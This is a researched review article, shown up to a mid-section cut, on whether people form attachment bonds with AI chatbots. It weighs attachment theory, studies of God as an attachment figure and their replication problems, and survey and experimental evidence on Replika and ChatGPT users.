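# Do users treat AI assistants as attachment figures, and how should models respond?

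## What is an attachment figure?

An attachment figure is someone or something that a person feels is irreplaceable and seeks to be close to for safety and comfort, especially under threat. The concept comes from attachment theory, a psychological theory of why people form lasting bonds with particular others and turn to them when frightened, ill or alone. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory from the 1950s onward, starting with the bond between infants and the adults who raise them. Later researchers extended it to romantic partners, close friends and God.

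The idea that chatbots can be attachment figures is recent and disputed. Some users talk to a chatbot when they are upset, feel steadier afterwards, and grieve when the company changes the software. If these bonds are attachments, researchers can use decades of research on people to predict who will form them, how users will react to a loss, and which kinds of comfort leave a person stronger. Those predictions are much less reliable if the bond is only fondness or routine.

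### How the attachment system works

Human infants cannot feed or defend themselves, so those who stayed close to a protective adult were more likely to survive. Bowlby argued that natural selection had therefore given humans an inborn system for keeping close. Threat switches the system on, and Davis and Granqvist (2026), in *Attachment, Religion, and Spirituality*, list fear, pain, fatigue, sickness and separation among its triggers. For example, a toddler playing in a park hears a dog bark, runs to her father and clings to his leg. After a minute in his arms she feels safe, the system switches off, and she goes back to playing. Her return to play is as central to the theory as the clinging, because feeling safe frees a child to explore.

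The psychologist Mary Ainsworth studied attachment with the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure of about twenty minutes in which a one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother twice leaves and comes back. Ainsworth paid most attention to the reunions. She called babies secure if they went to their mothers, calmed down and returned to the toys, as about two-thirds of her Baltimore sample did. Some babies ignored the returning mother, although later heart rate recordings showed that such babies were under strain. Others clung, cried angrily and could not settle. Ainsworth classified babies less by how much they cried than by whether they could use the mother to recover.

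This work produced the four markers that researchers look for in any suspected attachment. Proximity maintenance means keeping physically or psychologically close to the figure. A toddler crawls after a parent, while an adult may need only a phone call. The figure is a safe haven when it gives comfort in distress. It is a secure base when it gives the confidence to explore and act independently, as when a student takes a job abroad knowing she can call her parents. Separation distress covers both distress at the figure's absence and grief at its loss. Davis and Granqvist describe a typical reaction to separation that begins with protest, which may bring the figure back. If protest fails, the person despairs, then gradually detaches and learns to cope alone or forms new bonds.

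A person who fits the markers is an attachment figure only if they are also irreplaceable. A frightened patient may take comfort from a kind night nurse and be sorry when her shift ends, but another kind nurse could take her place. A widow's grief is different because meeting an equally considerate man would not make up for losing her husband.

Davis and Granqvist also define attachment as a bond between "perceived living beings", so the definition depends on whether a person perceives the other as alive. God fits this definition for a believer. A child's worn blanket can soothe, and the child may refuse a new one, but the blanket doesn't qualify unless the child thinks it is alive. A chatbot is harder to classify because many users respond to it socially even though they know it is software.

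Attachment need not be mutual. A baby is attached to its mother, but attachment theory treats her devotion to the baby as part of a separate caregiving system. Adult partners usually take turns seeking and giving care. So a user could be attached to a chatbot even though it does not need the user and perhaps feels nothing.

### What happens after a threat

Mario Mikulincer and Phillip Shaver, psychologists who study attachment in adults, say the attachment system works through a sequence of three judgements, which are often quick and partly unconscious. Suppose a woman finds a lump under her arm on a Sunday evening.

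1. **Is there a threat?** If she takes the lump for an insect bite, nothing further happens. If it frightens her, the attachment system switches on, and she thinks of the people who make her feel safe.
2. **Is an attachment figure available and responsive?** She rings her husband, who is travelling. He picks up, listens, and offers to come to the appointment. She calms down and starts looking for the clinic's number. Sometimes the memory of how he has helped before is enough, without the call.
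3. **If not, is it worth trying harder to get close?** Perhaps he does not answer, or he brushes her off. If she has learned that enough protest eventually wins attention, she rings again and again and reads his silence as a lack of love. If she has learned that asking brings rejection, she puts the phone away, tells herself it is nothing and does the ironing.

Mikulincer and Shaver call the insistent response hyperactivation and the suppressed one deactivation. Neither meets her need as the answered call did. Hyperactivation keeps her alarmed, and deactivation only hides the need.

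Experiments support the first step. In studies published in 2002, Mikulincer, Omri Gillath and Shaver flashed a threatening word, such as "failure", too briefly for participants to read it consciously. Participants then recognised the names of their attachment figures faster than they did after a neutral word. The threatening word did not speed up their recognition of the names of other people they knew. This suggests that threat brings to mind attachment figures in particular, not everyone familiar.

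A chatbot that replies within seconds at any hour seems well suited to the second step in terms of availability. Responsiveness is harder, because a prompt and sympathetic answer may still miss what the person needs.

### What people bring to a new bond

People differ in how easily they find security at the second step, and in whether they tend toward hyperactivation or deactivation when they don't find it. Attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned or not cared for enough, goes with hyperactivation. Attachment avoidance, a tendency to avoid closeness and reliance on others, goes with deactivation. Researchers usually measure both in adults with questionnaires that treat them as matters of degree. Someone low on both is secure, and someone can also be high on both.

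These dispositions rest on internal working models, the learned expectations about oneself and others that a person carries from one relationship into the next. In Davis and Granqvist's account, a secure person expects to be lovable and capable and expects others to respond. An avoidant person also feels capable, but alone, and expects little from anyone. An anxious person doubts their own worth and finds other people unpredictable. Early relationships have an outsized influence on these expectations, but later ones can revise them, especially when they contradict earlier experience sharply and for a long time.

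None of this should be used to diagnose individuals. Davis and Granqvist caution that the effects behind these principles are often small to moderate, so many people do not fit them. Some, for example, become secure after fairly insensitive care. The same caution applies to any prediction about which users will bond with a chatbot.

### What attachment is not

Attachment is different from liking, the state people most easily confuse with it. You can enjoy lunch with a colleague every day for years and never think of calling him from a hospital bed. Attachment can also occur without liking. Children attach to parents who treat them badly, and adults sometimes stay attached to a former partner they have come to dislike.

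People often repeat a behaviour out of habit, without any bond. A commuter who buys coffee at the same kiosk each morning is annoyed to find it shut, then walks to the next one. Daily use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of attachment. Stronger evidence would be that the user went to it especially when afraid and found that a substitute did not help.

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see human qualities in things that are not human. It may be necessary for attachment to a machine, because an attachment figure must be perceived as a living being, but it is not sufficient. A driver who names her car and pleads with it to start on a cold morning is anthropomorphizing it, but she does not turn to it for comfort after a bereavement.

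Ties to celebrities, which psychologists call parasocial because they are one-sided, are a closer case. A fan may follow a singer for decades and weep at her death, though the singer never knew the fan existed. Most such ties rest on admiration and familiarity, and the singer cannot respond when the fan is frightened. Because a chatbot can respond, and can refer to what the user said earlier, it differs from a celebrity in the way most relevant to attachment theory.

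Dependence here means reliance that narrows a person's other relationships, choices or ability to cope. A man who rings his brother after a bad day and then deals with the problem is relying on him, but he is dependent if he has dropped his friends and cannot accept a job until his brother approves. Attachment can exist with or without this narrowing, and a good secure base should counteract it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how people respond to AI companions, makes a similar point in Boles (2026), *Chatbot attachment issues*: "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se." He says that it can give people a sense of security and make them more resilient, but that it also exposes them to harm from the AI company's decisions.

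Addiction involves craving, loss of control, and continued use despite serious harm. A gambler who has lost the rent money goes back to the slot machines, and usually any machine will do. Attachment, by contrast, is to a particular person or thing, although someone could be both attached to a chatbot and unable to stop using it.

### Companion apps, assistants and the number of users

A companion app is a chatbot product built for an ongoing personal relationship, such as Replika. An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, though many people also confide in assistants they first used for practical tasks. People who install Replika are often looking for a relationship, so findings about them may not hold for the far larger number of people who use assistants.

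The most widely quoted figure for personal use is 27% of US adults, often credited to a Washington Post poll of September 2026. The number comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, and refers to adults who use the internet. The polling firm YouGov did the interviews in May, and Post journalists helped with the questionnaire. Respondents counted as "companion users" if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One was entertainment, which 66% of the group reported. Only 32% had discussed their feelings, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat.

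Despite the name, these people mostly use assistants. In the poll's published tables, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% of the group and Gemini for 27%. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, was the main one for 1%.

*Americans and AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. Ten per cent reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). These figures are lower than Elon's 27% mostly because they cover narrower uses. Of Elon's 27%, 32% discuss their feelings with a chatbot and 20% turn to one when lonely, which is about 9% and 5% of adult internet users. The two surveys therefore roughly agree on how common the more intimate uses are.

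Younger people report more emotional and social use of AI. One in five adults under 30 said they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025, and about a third said they used AI companions for social interaction or relationships. The survey counted both companion apps and assistants used for personal conversation as AI companions, so its result cannot separate the two. A Gallup survey, described in Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, people with an AI companion most often rated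 the relationship as middling.

Distress also seems to make people more likely to turn to AI for support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval, published that November, in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Attachment theory would predict this increase, because threat activates the attachment system. But distressed people also turn to helplines and sleeping pills, and few are attached to either, so seeking help from AI when distressed is not enough to show attachment.

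The Elon poll, run by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, asked questions a little closer to the markers of attachment. Among its companion users, 51% said they felt better after talking to AI when stressed or upset. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% not at all. The wording of a question can change such answers considerably. When the pollsters asked directly whether AI was a friend, 31% said yes. Rainie and Husser show that only 17% picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when offered a choice of descriptions, while 45% called it just a tool.

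The poll did not include the most direct question about irreplaceability, which is whether a different chatbot would do as well. A few respondents addressed it in their written comments. One wrote, "I would drop the AI tool I use now for a better one." Another called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me."

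## How was it tested whether God can be an attachment figure?

Psychologists were studying bonds with an unseen figure long before chatbots existed. In 1990 Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver proposed that a believer's relationship with God could be an attachment in Bowlby's sense. Pehr Granqvist of Stockholm University later led many of the experiments on the idea. Ainsworth could watch a baby crawl to its mother, but God is invisible and silent, so the researchers had to work out what seeking, comfort and confidence would look like in a believer.

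### Why God looked like a candidate

Kirkpatrick started from the resemblance between God and an attachment figure. Believers trust God to protect and comfort them when danger threatens, and at other times knowing that God is there helps them face ordinary difficulties. In attachment theory, the first function is called a safe haven and the second a secure base. "The analogy is striking," Kirkpatrick wrote, in a passage quoted in *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity*.

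God's resemblance to an attachment figure proves little, but it led to a prediction. If God is an attachment figure, people should turn to God more when they are frightened, ill or separated from someone they rely on than at ordinary times.

Judaism, Christianity and Islam also describe a God who would make a very good attachment figure. Bowlby said that children see their attachment figures as stronger and wiser than themselves. Davis and Granqvist point out that believers learn that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and always present, whereas a human parent may be mistaken, asleep or no longer alive.

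A sceptic could object that a child's imaginary friend is always present too. *The Links Between Insecure Attachment to God, Divine Struggles, and Happiness* notes that children lose interest in imaginary companions, while adults in most cultures go on revering God. That explains why the bond lasts, but not why it counts as an attachment. A better reply is that even a bond with a living person works partly through imagination. For example, remembering her husband's help can be enough to calm a wife. *Attachment theory and religion* (Cherniak, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2021) argues that the mental development that lets children draw comfort from an absent parent also lets them relate to a God they cannot touch.

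Even if God can be an attachment figure, God's silence may prevent the bond from making an insecure person more secure. A kind reply from a husband can surprise a woman who expected a rebuff, and enough such surprises may change what she expects of people. Mikulincer and Shaver (2020), in *Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood*, argue that symbolic figures such as God cannot change someone's expectations in this way, because an insecure person's picture of them merely reflects the expectations she already has.

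### What believers report

Much of the early evidence came from asking believers what they do and feel. For proximity maintenance, researchers looked at prayer and worship. Cherniak and colleagues interpret some rituals, such as raising the arms, as requests for a safe haven. Toddlers make the same gesture when they want to be picked up.

Davis and Granqvist cite studies that followed people through natural disasters, terrorist attacks and bereavement as evidence that people under great strain turn to God as a safe haven. For the secure base, they cite research on seriously ill adults. Patients with a secure relationship with God were the most likely to show a "fighting spirit", while those with an insecure one tended more toward hopelessness. A 2006 study by Beck, which Cherniak and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing exploration in Ainsworth's sense. It found that people securely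 attached to God were more curious about theological questions and more tolerant of other views, although they held firmly to their own beliefs.

Separation is harder to study because a God who is everywhere cannot leave, though believers can feel that he has. Irreplaceability has the weakest support. Davis and Granqvist base it largely on the religious teaching that there is only one such God, but a monotheist who says that no other god would do may simply be repeating that teaching.

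Interviews can partly distinguish a personal bond with God from learned doctrine. *Attachment and coping in psychosis in relation to spiritual figures* examined interviews with 46 people, some with psychosis and some without, for the markers of attachment, and classified 32 of them as having a spiritual figure who functioned as an attachment figure. One patient said of God, "I'm scared he'll get tired of me if I ask for help too often." Few people learn this fear in church, so the remark is better evidence of a personal bond than a statement of doctrine would be.

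In *Religion as attachment* (2010), Granqvist, Mikulincer and Shaver concluded that believers' perceived relationships with God meet the definition of attachment. That conclusion is shaky if it rests on self-report alone. A questionnaire about God may ask whether he comforts you, and one about well-being may ask whether you feel at peace. If the answers correlate, the researcher may have asked nearly the same question twice, a problem Cherniak and colleagues acknowledge. Religious people may also answer as they think a good believer should.

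Causation can also run in the opposite direction. Cherniak and colleagues describe a study of Belgian nursing home residents in which depressive feelings predicted a later rise in insecure attachment to God. Some of the hopeless patients may likewise have lost hope before they lost trust in God.

### Hidden threats and thoughts of God

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. The researcher decides who receives a threat, so earlier differences between people are less likely to explain the result. The usual technique is priming, or exposing people to a word or idea and measuring its effect on what they do next. Some primes are subliminal, such as the word "failure" in Mikulincer, Gillath and Shaver's 2002 experiments, which was shown too briefly to read. Participants who can't read the prime have little chance to give the pious answer on purpose.

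In 2004 Birgegard and Granqvist published three such experiments, with 29, 47 and 89 participants. The hidden message suggested separation from God in the first and third experiments, and separation from the participant's mother in the second. Participants who remembered secure relationships with their parents turned more toward God after these messages, but the others did not show the same increase.

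The experiment about mothers is the most interesting of the three. A message about losing God could bring him to mind simply by mentioning him, without any help from the attachment system. A message about losing one's mother doesn't mention God, so if people respond to it by wanting to be closer to him, he seems to be standing in for her. However, the theory predicts that threat makes believers in general seek God, whereas the increase in this experiment depended on how people remembered their childhoods. The experiment also had only 47 participants, which is very few for establishing a pattern of that kind.

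In 2007, Granqvist, Ljungdahl and Dickie tried a gentler method with forty children aged five to seven, from Christian and non-religious homes. The children heard short stories about a child in a picture, who was either in a situation that should activate attachment or in a neutral one. They then placed a symbol for God nearer to or further from the pictured child. They put God closer when the pictured child was in trouble, and this difference was larger among securely attached children.

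The test used no hidden words, and five-year-olds are less practised than adults at giving the approved answer. But the frightened child was fictional. A boy who has heard that God looks after people might put the symbol where it seems to fit the story, just as he would put a fire engine next to a burning house.

The most systematic experiments are in *Experimental findings on god as an attachment figure* (Granqvist, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2012), which reports four studies of Israeli Jews. The first was a survey, and the other three used subliminal primes. Two of these three used the lexical decision task, in which participants see a string of letters and press a key to show whether it is a real word. People respond faster to words that are already easy to bring to mind.

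In the second study, which followed the design of the 2002 experiments, a subliminal threat made participants faster to recognise words related to God. The third study reversed the order, and the subliminal word "God" made people faster to recognise positive words connected with a secure base. In the fourth, a subliminal religious symbol made people like neutral material more. The effects were weaker in people high in attachment avoidance.

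In the same study by Granqvist and colleagues, the findings were mostly independent of how religious the participants were, which is awkward for the theory. One would expect a bond with God to be stronger in devout people than in people who rarely think about him. An alternative explanation is that people learn from their culture to associate danger with God and God with protection. An atheist might mutter "God help us" when a plane drops because of this association, without having a relationship with God. The 2002 experiments guarded better against this alternative because they compared each participant's attachment figures with other people the participant knew. A similar test for God would compare him with something else that people associate with rescue, such as an ambulance.

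None of these three priming studies shows that anyone calmed down. Thinking of God faster after a threat is a first step in seeking comfort, and liking neutral material better is at most weak evidence of relief. The evidence that contact with God calms a frightened person is still mainly what believers say about prayer.

### Do reminders of God make people bolder?

A secure base should make people more willing to explore. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, tested a similar idea in seven studies of whether reminders of God make people take more risks. They expected the effect only for risks without a moral side, such as skydiving, because religion discourages morally charged risks such as drug use and gambling.

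In the first study, 61 adults recruited online made short sentences out of jumbled words. For half of them, some of the words related to God, such as "divine" and "spirit". Everyone then rated how likely they were to do each of 40 risky things on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the religious words averaged 2.61, and the others 2.32. In the second study, 202 people named a recreational risk they had been considering, and those who had seen religious words said they were more likely to take it within a month than the others did.

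Other studies in the series measured behaviour. People who had read religious words chose to read about more aspects of skydiving. After reading a paragraph about God, 95.5% of participants agreed to look at bright colours that could supposedly damage their eyes, in return for a shorter task and 25 cents, compared with 84.3% of those who had read about something else. On a social network, mentioning God drew more clicks to an advert for skydiving and fewer to one about how to bribe. In another study, reminders of God made risky activities seem less dangerous. In the last of the seven studies, thinking about their relationship with God made people more willing to take a risk only if they saw God as a reliable protector.

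Even if all of this were solid, it would fit the idea of a secure base only loosely. A toddler who feels safe goes back to playing without putting herself in serious danger. Ainsworth would not have counted risking your eyesight for 25 cents as exploration.

The results were not reliable. Gervais, McKee and Malik (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, repeated the first two studies with 1,104 participants. They preregistered the work, publishing their plans and criteria for success before collecting data. They also showed their materials to the original researchers, who agreed that the copies were faithful.

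Neither effect reappeared. The original studies had found differences of d = 0.57 and d = 0.32, where d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Gervais and colleagues found 0.14 and −0.11. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second was in the opposite direction from the original effect. Participants' belief in God made no difference to the results. When Gervais and colleagues combined the two original studies with their own, the data were about eleven times more likely if reminders of God had no effect than under a standard alternative in which they had one. Participants made a well-known reasoning error in the expected way on another task, so they were not simply careless.

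FORRT's catalogue of replications has an entry, *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, that lists another failed attempt, from a collection of student projects. Gervais and colleagues also mention a 2018 replication of another study in the series, which contradicted the original. The replication team included Laurin, Mikulincer and Granqvist, so they knew about the problem. Yet in 2026 Davis and Granqvist cite the seven studies as evidence that God is a secure base, and they do not mention the failed replications.

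Laurin returned to the question with Cindel White and Chloe Dean. They suspected that jumbled sentences were too weak a reminder to affect anybody. According to Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*, they asked American Christians to think explicitly about God's influence on their lives, then measured their willingness to take career, recreational and social risks. The study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before the results existed. Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking* reports 631 participants.

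This time there was an effect (d = 0.28). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had been thinking about God would be more willing to take risks about 58% of the time. The difference is modest and concerns what people say they would do. *God makes you risky?*, from Laurin's own Magic Lab, words the key finding carefully, stating that people who think about God "say they're more willing to take risks".

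The experiments therefore support a weaker version of the secure-base claim, that Christians who deliberately think about God feel somewhat readier to take risks, including useful ones such as moving for a job. The experiments give no good reason to think that a passing reminder has the same effect, or that people act on the feeling.

The failed replications also weaken the evidence from the subliminal studies, but only indirectly, because Gervais and colleagues, like Kupor and colleagues, used words that participants could read. Still, if visible religious words had no detectable effect on more than a thousand people, it is hard to put much trust in effects found by showing 29 or 47 people words they could not read. The 2012 experiments are better evidence because they found related effects with different measures, but they still need a large preregistered replication more than another variation.

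### What would count as attachment

This research suggests three tests for any other suspected attachment figure, including a chatbot. First, a threat should make people seek the figure more, and the increase should be larger than for other things they like or use every day. Second, contact with the figure should then calm them better than a substitute would. Third, once they feel secure, they should explore more, for example by taking on a harder task or meeting someone new.

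The evidence that God meets the three criteria varies in strength. The evidence that people turn to him under threat is fairly good, because studies of real disasters and bereavements agree with the experiments. The evidence that he calms them comes mostly from believers' own reports, and the evidence that he helps them explore comes mostly from a small change in the risks people say they would take. Chatbots should have to meet at least this standard of evidence, but not a much higher one.

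Describing a relationship with God or an AI assistant in warm terms isn't enough to show attachment. A man may sincerely tick "very close" on every question about God, but if he calls his sister when his biopsy result comes, and only her voice calms him, then she is his attachment figure and the questionnaire has measured something other than attachment.

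## Do bonds with chatbots pass the same tests?

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four markers of attachment unusually strongly. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reviewed twelve studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not show attachment.

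Both sides accept that some people form bonds with chatbots that matter to them, but they disagree about whether those bonds work as attachments do. Most of the evidence comes from Replika, a companion app, and the thinner evidence on assistants points to a weaker bond. However, *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 204 heavy chatbot users and interviews with 30, suggests that flexible language models may blur the division between companions and productivity tools.

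### Proximity maintenance

For *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, Xie and Pentina (2022) interviewed 14 Replika users during the Covid-19 pandemic. They recruited 12 of them by messaging 42 people who had recently posted in a Replika group on Reddit. The users chatted with the app daily, for ten minutes to several hours. A few kept it open while they worked, and some always talked to it before going to sleep.

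De Freitas says these habits resemble proximity maintenance, but they also resemble the habits of someone who keeps the radio on. People who post in a Replika forum are probably among the app's most devoted users, yet only nine of the 14 reported any attachment or connection. One man had chatted with two Replikas long enough to reach high levels in the app, but he felt no bond with either because they were "merely programs".

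De Freitas has better evidence from surveys he ran with Castelo and other colleagues. They asked Replika users how close they felt to their companion and to others, including strangers, colleagues, close friends, relatives, brands and apps. Users felt closer to the companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users, asked similar questions, consistently ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

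This finding separates companion apps from assistants more clearly than any other. But the Replika sample included only active users, so it left out everyone who tried the app and got bored. Feeling close to someone is also different from seeking them out when frightened.

The most direct evidence on assistants comes from Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio's *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (2025). In April 2024, they recruited 56 Chinese adults, with an average age of 24, who had used AI such as ChatGPT. They adapted a standard questionnaire about whom people turn to, with two questions for each of three attachment functions.

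| Function | People who would include AI among those they... | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | most like to spend time with | 23% |
| Proximity | don't like to be away from | 45% |
| Safe haven | want to be with when upset or down | 20% |
| Safe haven | would count on for advice | 75% |
| Secure base | would tell first about an achievement | 16% |
| Secure base | can always count on | 39% |

The best sign of proximity maintenance here is that 45% don't like to be away from AI, though many people would say the same of their phones. Only about half that percentage count AI among the company they most enjoy.

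### Safe haven

The Replika users in Xie and Pentina's study often talked to the chatbot about their worries, and some turned to it when they felt anxious or lonely. Several had first downloaded it at a bad time. One was ill with no family nearby, two had just been through a breakup, and another had graduated when the pandemic had left few jobs. Xie and Pentina interpreted this as activation of the attachment system, because people seek an attachment figure when they feel threatened.

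But someone downloading an app for the first time has no bond with it yet. A woman who calls a helpline after a breakup wants comfort, but she is not attached to whoever answers. Better evidence of attachment would be users returning to Replika in later crises when they could have gone to someone else. Replika was also not always responsive in a crisis. Users complained that words like "anxiety" or "depression" could trigger scripted self-help advice that ignored the rest of the conversation. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so this complaint may no longer hold.

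Some experiments have measured comfort directly. De Freitas reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. Over a week of use, the companion relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not build up.

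This is good evidence that companions comfort people, and it includes the comparison with substitutes that a test of attachment needs. But the companion comforted people about as much as a stranger did, which is a problem for De Freitas. Nobody is attached to a stranger, so attachment isn't needed to explain comfort of that size. In another experiment he describes, participants texted daily with either an AI companion or a randomly assigned human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Both objections are fair, but a real attachment would probably also need some prior contact and memory of earlier conversations.

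Loneliness is also a milder state than fear. The most serious reports come from a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. If they are right, the app was a safe haven for them in the fullest sense, but a survey can't show whether other help would have done the same.

The table above shows that far more people count on assistants for advice than for comfort. Yang and Oshio counted AI as a safe haven for anyone who said yes to either question, which gave them 77%, or 43 people. Of those, 42 had said they would count on AI for advice, so the question about being upset added only one person. Someone who counts on ChatGPT to explain a tenancy agreement has a useful adviser, but that is much less than a safe haven.

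A larger survey, published in *Technology in Society* in 2026, points to more intimate uses. It covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. According to Silicon Canals, at least a third reported some behaviour related to attachment, and about 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. But sharing secrets is a poor guide to attachment, since people also write things in diaries that they would not tell their spouses.

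### Secure base

De Freitas concedes that this marker "rests on the most tentative evidence". Studies have found that some users of companion apps do better in other parts of their lives, but he notes that researchers have rarely compared these gains with those from other kinds of support.

The most encouraging result comes from a six-week study of college students. Those who received a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. This comparison doesn't show whether a weekly phone call from an older student would have helped as much. De Freitas also cites the Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. Practising a conversation is preparation for exploring, but the survey did not track whether the teenagers then spoke to anyone.

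Xie and Pentina claim only "some evidence" for a secure base. Some of their users had become more open with friends, and one said that Replika "encourages me to venture new things". They also count a user who felt moved to explore the chatbot's own features, although a secure base is supposed to support exploration away from the attachment figure.

The figures for assistants are even less informative. Yang and Oshio report that 75% of their 56 participants used AI as a secure base, but their own table supports at most 55%. Nine people would tell AI first about an achievement and 22 felt they could always count on it, so at most 31 people said yes to at least one of these questions. Neither question measured whether anyone had tried something difficult because AI was there.

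### Separation distress

In Xie and Pentina's study, users who felt close to Replika expected to be "really sad" or to miss talking to it if they had to stop. People would also be sad to lose a favourite television series, so De Freitas and his colleagues tried to separate grief from disappointment. They asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and also losing a pet or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to be about as disappointed by the other losses as by losing the companion. But they expected to mourn the companion more than any of the other technologies, though less than a beloved pet.

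This is the best survey evidence for attachment to companions, because people who were merely annoyed at losing a product would have reported disappointment. Its weakness is that respondents were predicting their feelings. Boles describes users who have since grieved after companies changed their companions' personalities.

Distress at stopping could be withdrawal, like a smoker's, rather than a sign of attachment. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. To tell withdrawal from attachment, a researcher would need to know whether another chatbot relieves the distress, as another brand of cigarette relieves a smoker's.

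There is less evidence for assistants. Yang and Oshio's questionnaire covered three functions but not separation distress, except in the question about disliking being away. De Freitas reports that users complained after updates to both ChatGPT and Replika, but that Replika users' posts showed more sadness.

### Can people be anxious or avoidant toward AI?

If bonds with AI are attachments, people should differ in them along the same two dimensions as in human relationships, attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. To measure these dimensions, Yang and Oshio took statements from questionnaires about relationships with people and pets, wrote some new ones, and tested 20 of them on 63 people. After statistical analysis, they kept seven, which became the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale.

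Four of the seven statements measure anxiety. They concern asking AI for affection and intimacy, needing its affection to feel accepted, and wishing its feelings were as strong as one's own. The other three measure avoidance, with statements such as "I prefer not to be too close to AI." In the main study, 242 people answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.95 for avoidance and 2.26 for anxiety, so most people did not long for AI's affection.

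The statements separated fairly cleanly into the two dimensions, and people's scores were moderately stable over a month (a correlation of 0.69 for each dimension). This is weaker support for attachment than it looks, because Yang and Oshio wrote ten statements for each dimension and kept those that fitted, so finding two dimensions is not very surprising. A similar questionnaire about employers could show that some people crave their boss's approval while others keep their distance. The anxiety statements also leave out fear of abandonment, which is central to anxiety in human relationships. Yang and Oshio point out that users have little reason to fear that AI will abandon them.

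The links with human attachment were weak. Anxiety toward AI correlated at 0.17 with anxiety toward people, which means the two share about 3% of their variation (0.17 squared). For avoidance, the correlation was 0.00, so people who avoided closeness with others were no more or less likely to avoid it with AI.

Internal working models are supposed to carry over from one relationship to the next, so this could count against attachment. But Yang and Oshio note that people's bonds with pets also match their bonds with other people only loosely, and a chatbot that never gets upset or leaves may not trigger expectations formed in earlier relationships. Their prediction about use failed more clearly. Yang and Oshio expected people who were anxious toward AI to use it more, since anxious people seek more contact, but the correlation was −0.03. People who were avoidant toward AI did use it slightly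 less (−0.18).

Other researchers use "attachment" to mean something different. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral concern. Emotional closeness overlaps with the idea of a safe haven because it includes comfort. But people can have moral concern for a chatbot, such as thinking it wrong to insult one, without wanting it nearby in a crisis.

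### Are companions unusually strong attachment figures?

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features: whether they respond, seem to empathise, are available on demand, seem to have an inner life, validate feelings, refrain from judging, and invite care. Of these, a treasured object has only availability and a celebrity only an inner life. Pets do not offer much empathy or validation, and people are often busy or critical. De Freitas credits companions with all seven features, at least in part, and predicts that they will therefore draw out unusually strong attachment behaviour.

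The ratings are his own judgements, which he presents as idealised comparisons. A bigger problem is the inference from attractive features to strong attachment. Children attach even to harsh and neglectful parents, so the strength of a bond does not depend only on the quality of care. A figure who is always available should also leave the attachment system inactive more of the time. The seven features might make a bond with a companion more secure, or merely more convenient, without making it stronger.

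De Freitas's own results also fit the more modest claim that companions in these studies clearly surpass other technologies, but not the figures people are already attached to. Replika users felt closer to a family member than to Replika, and they expected to mourn a pet more than Replika. The companion relieved loneliness about as well as a stranger did.

ChatGPT is also available at any hour, answers what the user says and rarely judges, yet it ranked below every human relationship. This suggests that those features are not enough to produce strong attachment. De Freitas would answer that companion chatbots are more empathetic and that their makers build them for lasting bonds. But people who install Replika often already want a relationship, and only random assignment could separate the effect of the product from the wishes of the people who choose it.

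### The case against

Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University in Istanbul, told Dolan that researchers use words such as attachment, dependence and addiction "to describe very different experiences". Impram and Szabo's team therefore compared what each study had measured, whatever label it used, with the four classic functions of attachment. They separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from those that generate their own replies, because a robot seal in a care home and a Replika girlfriend may have little in common.

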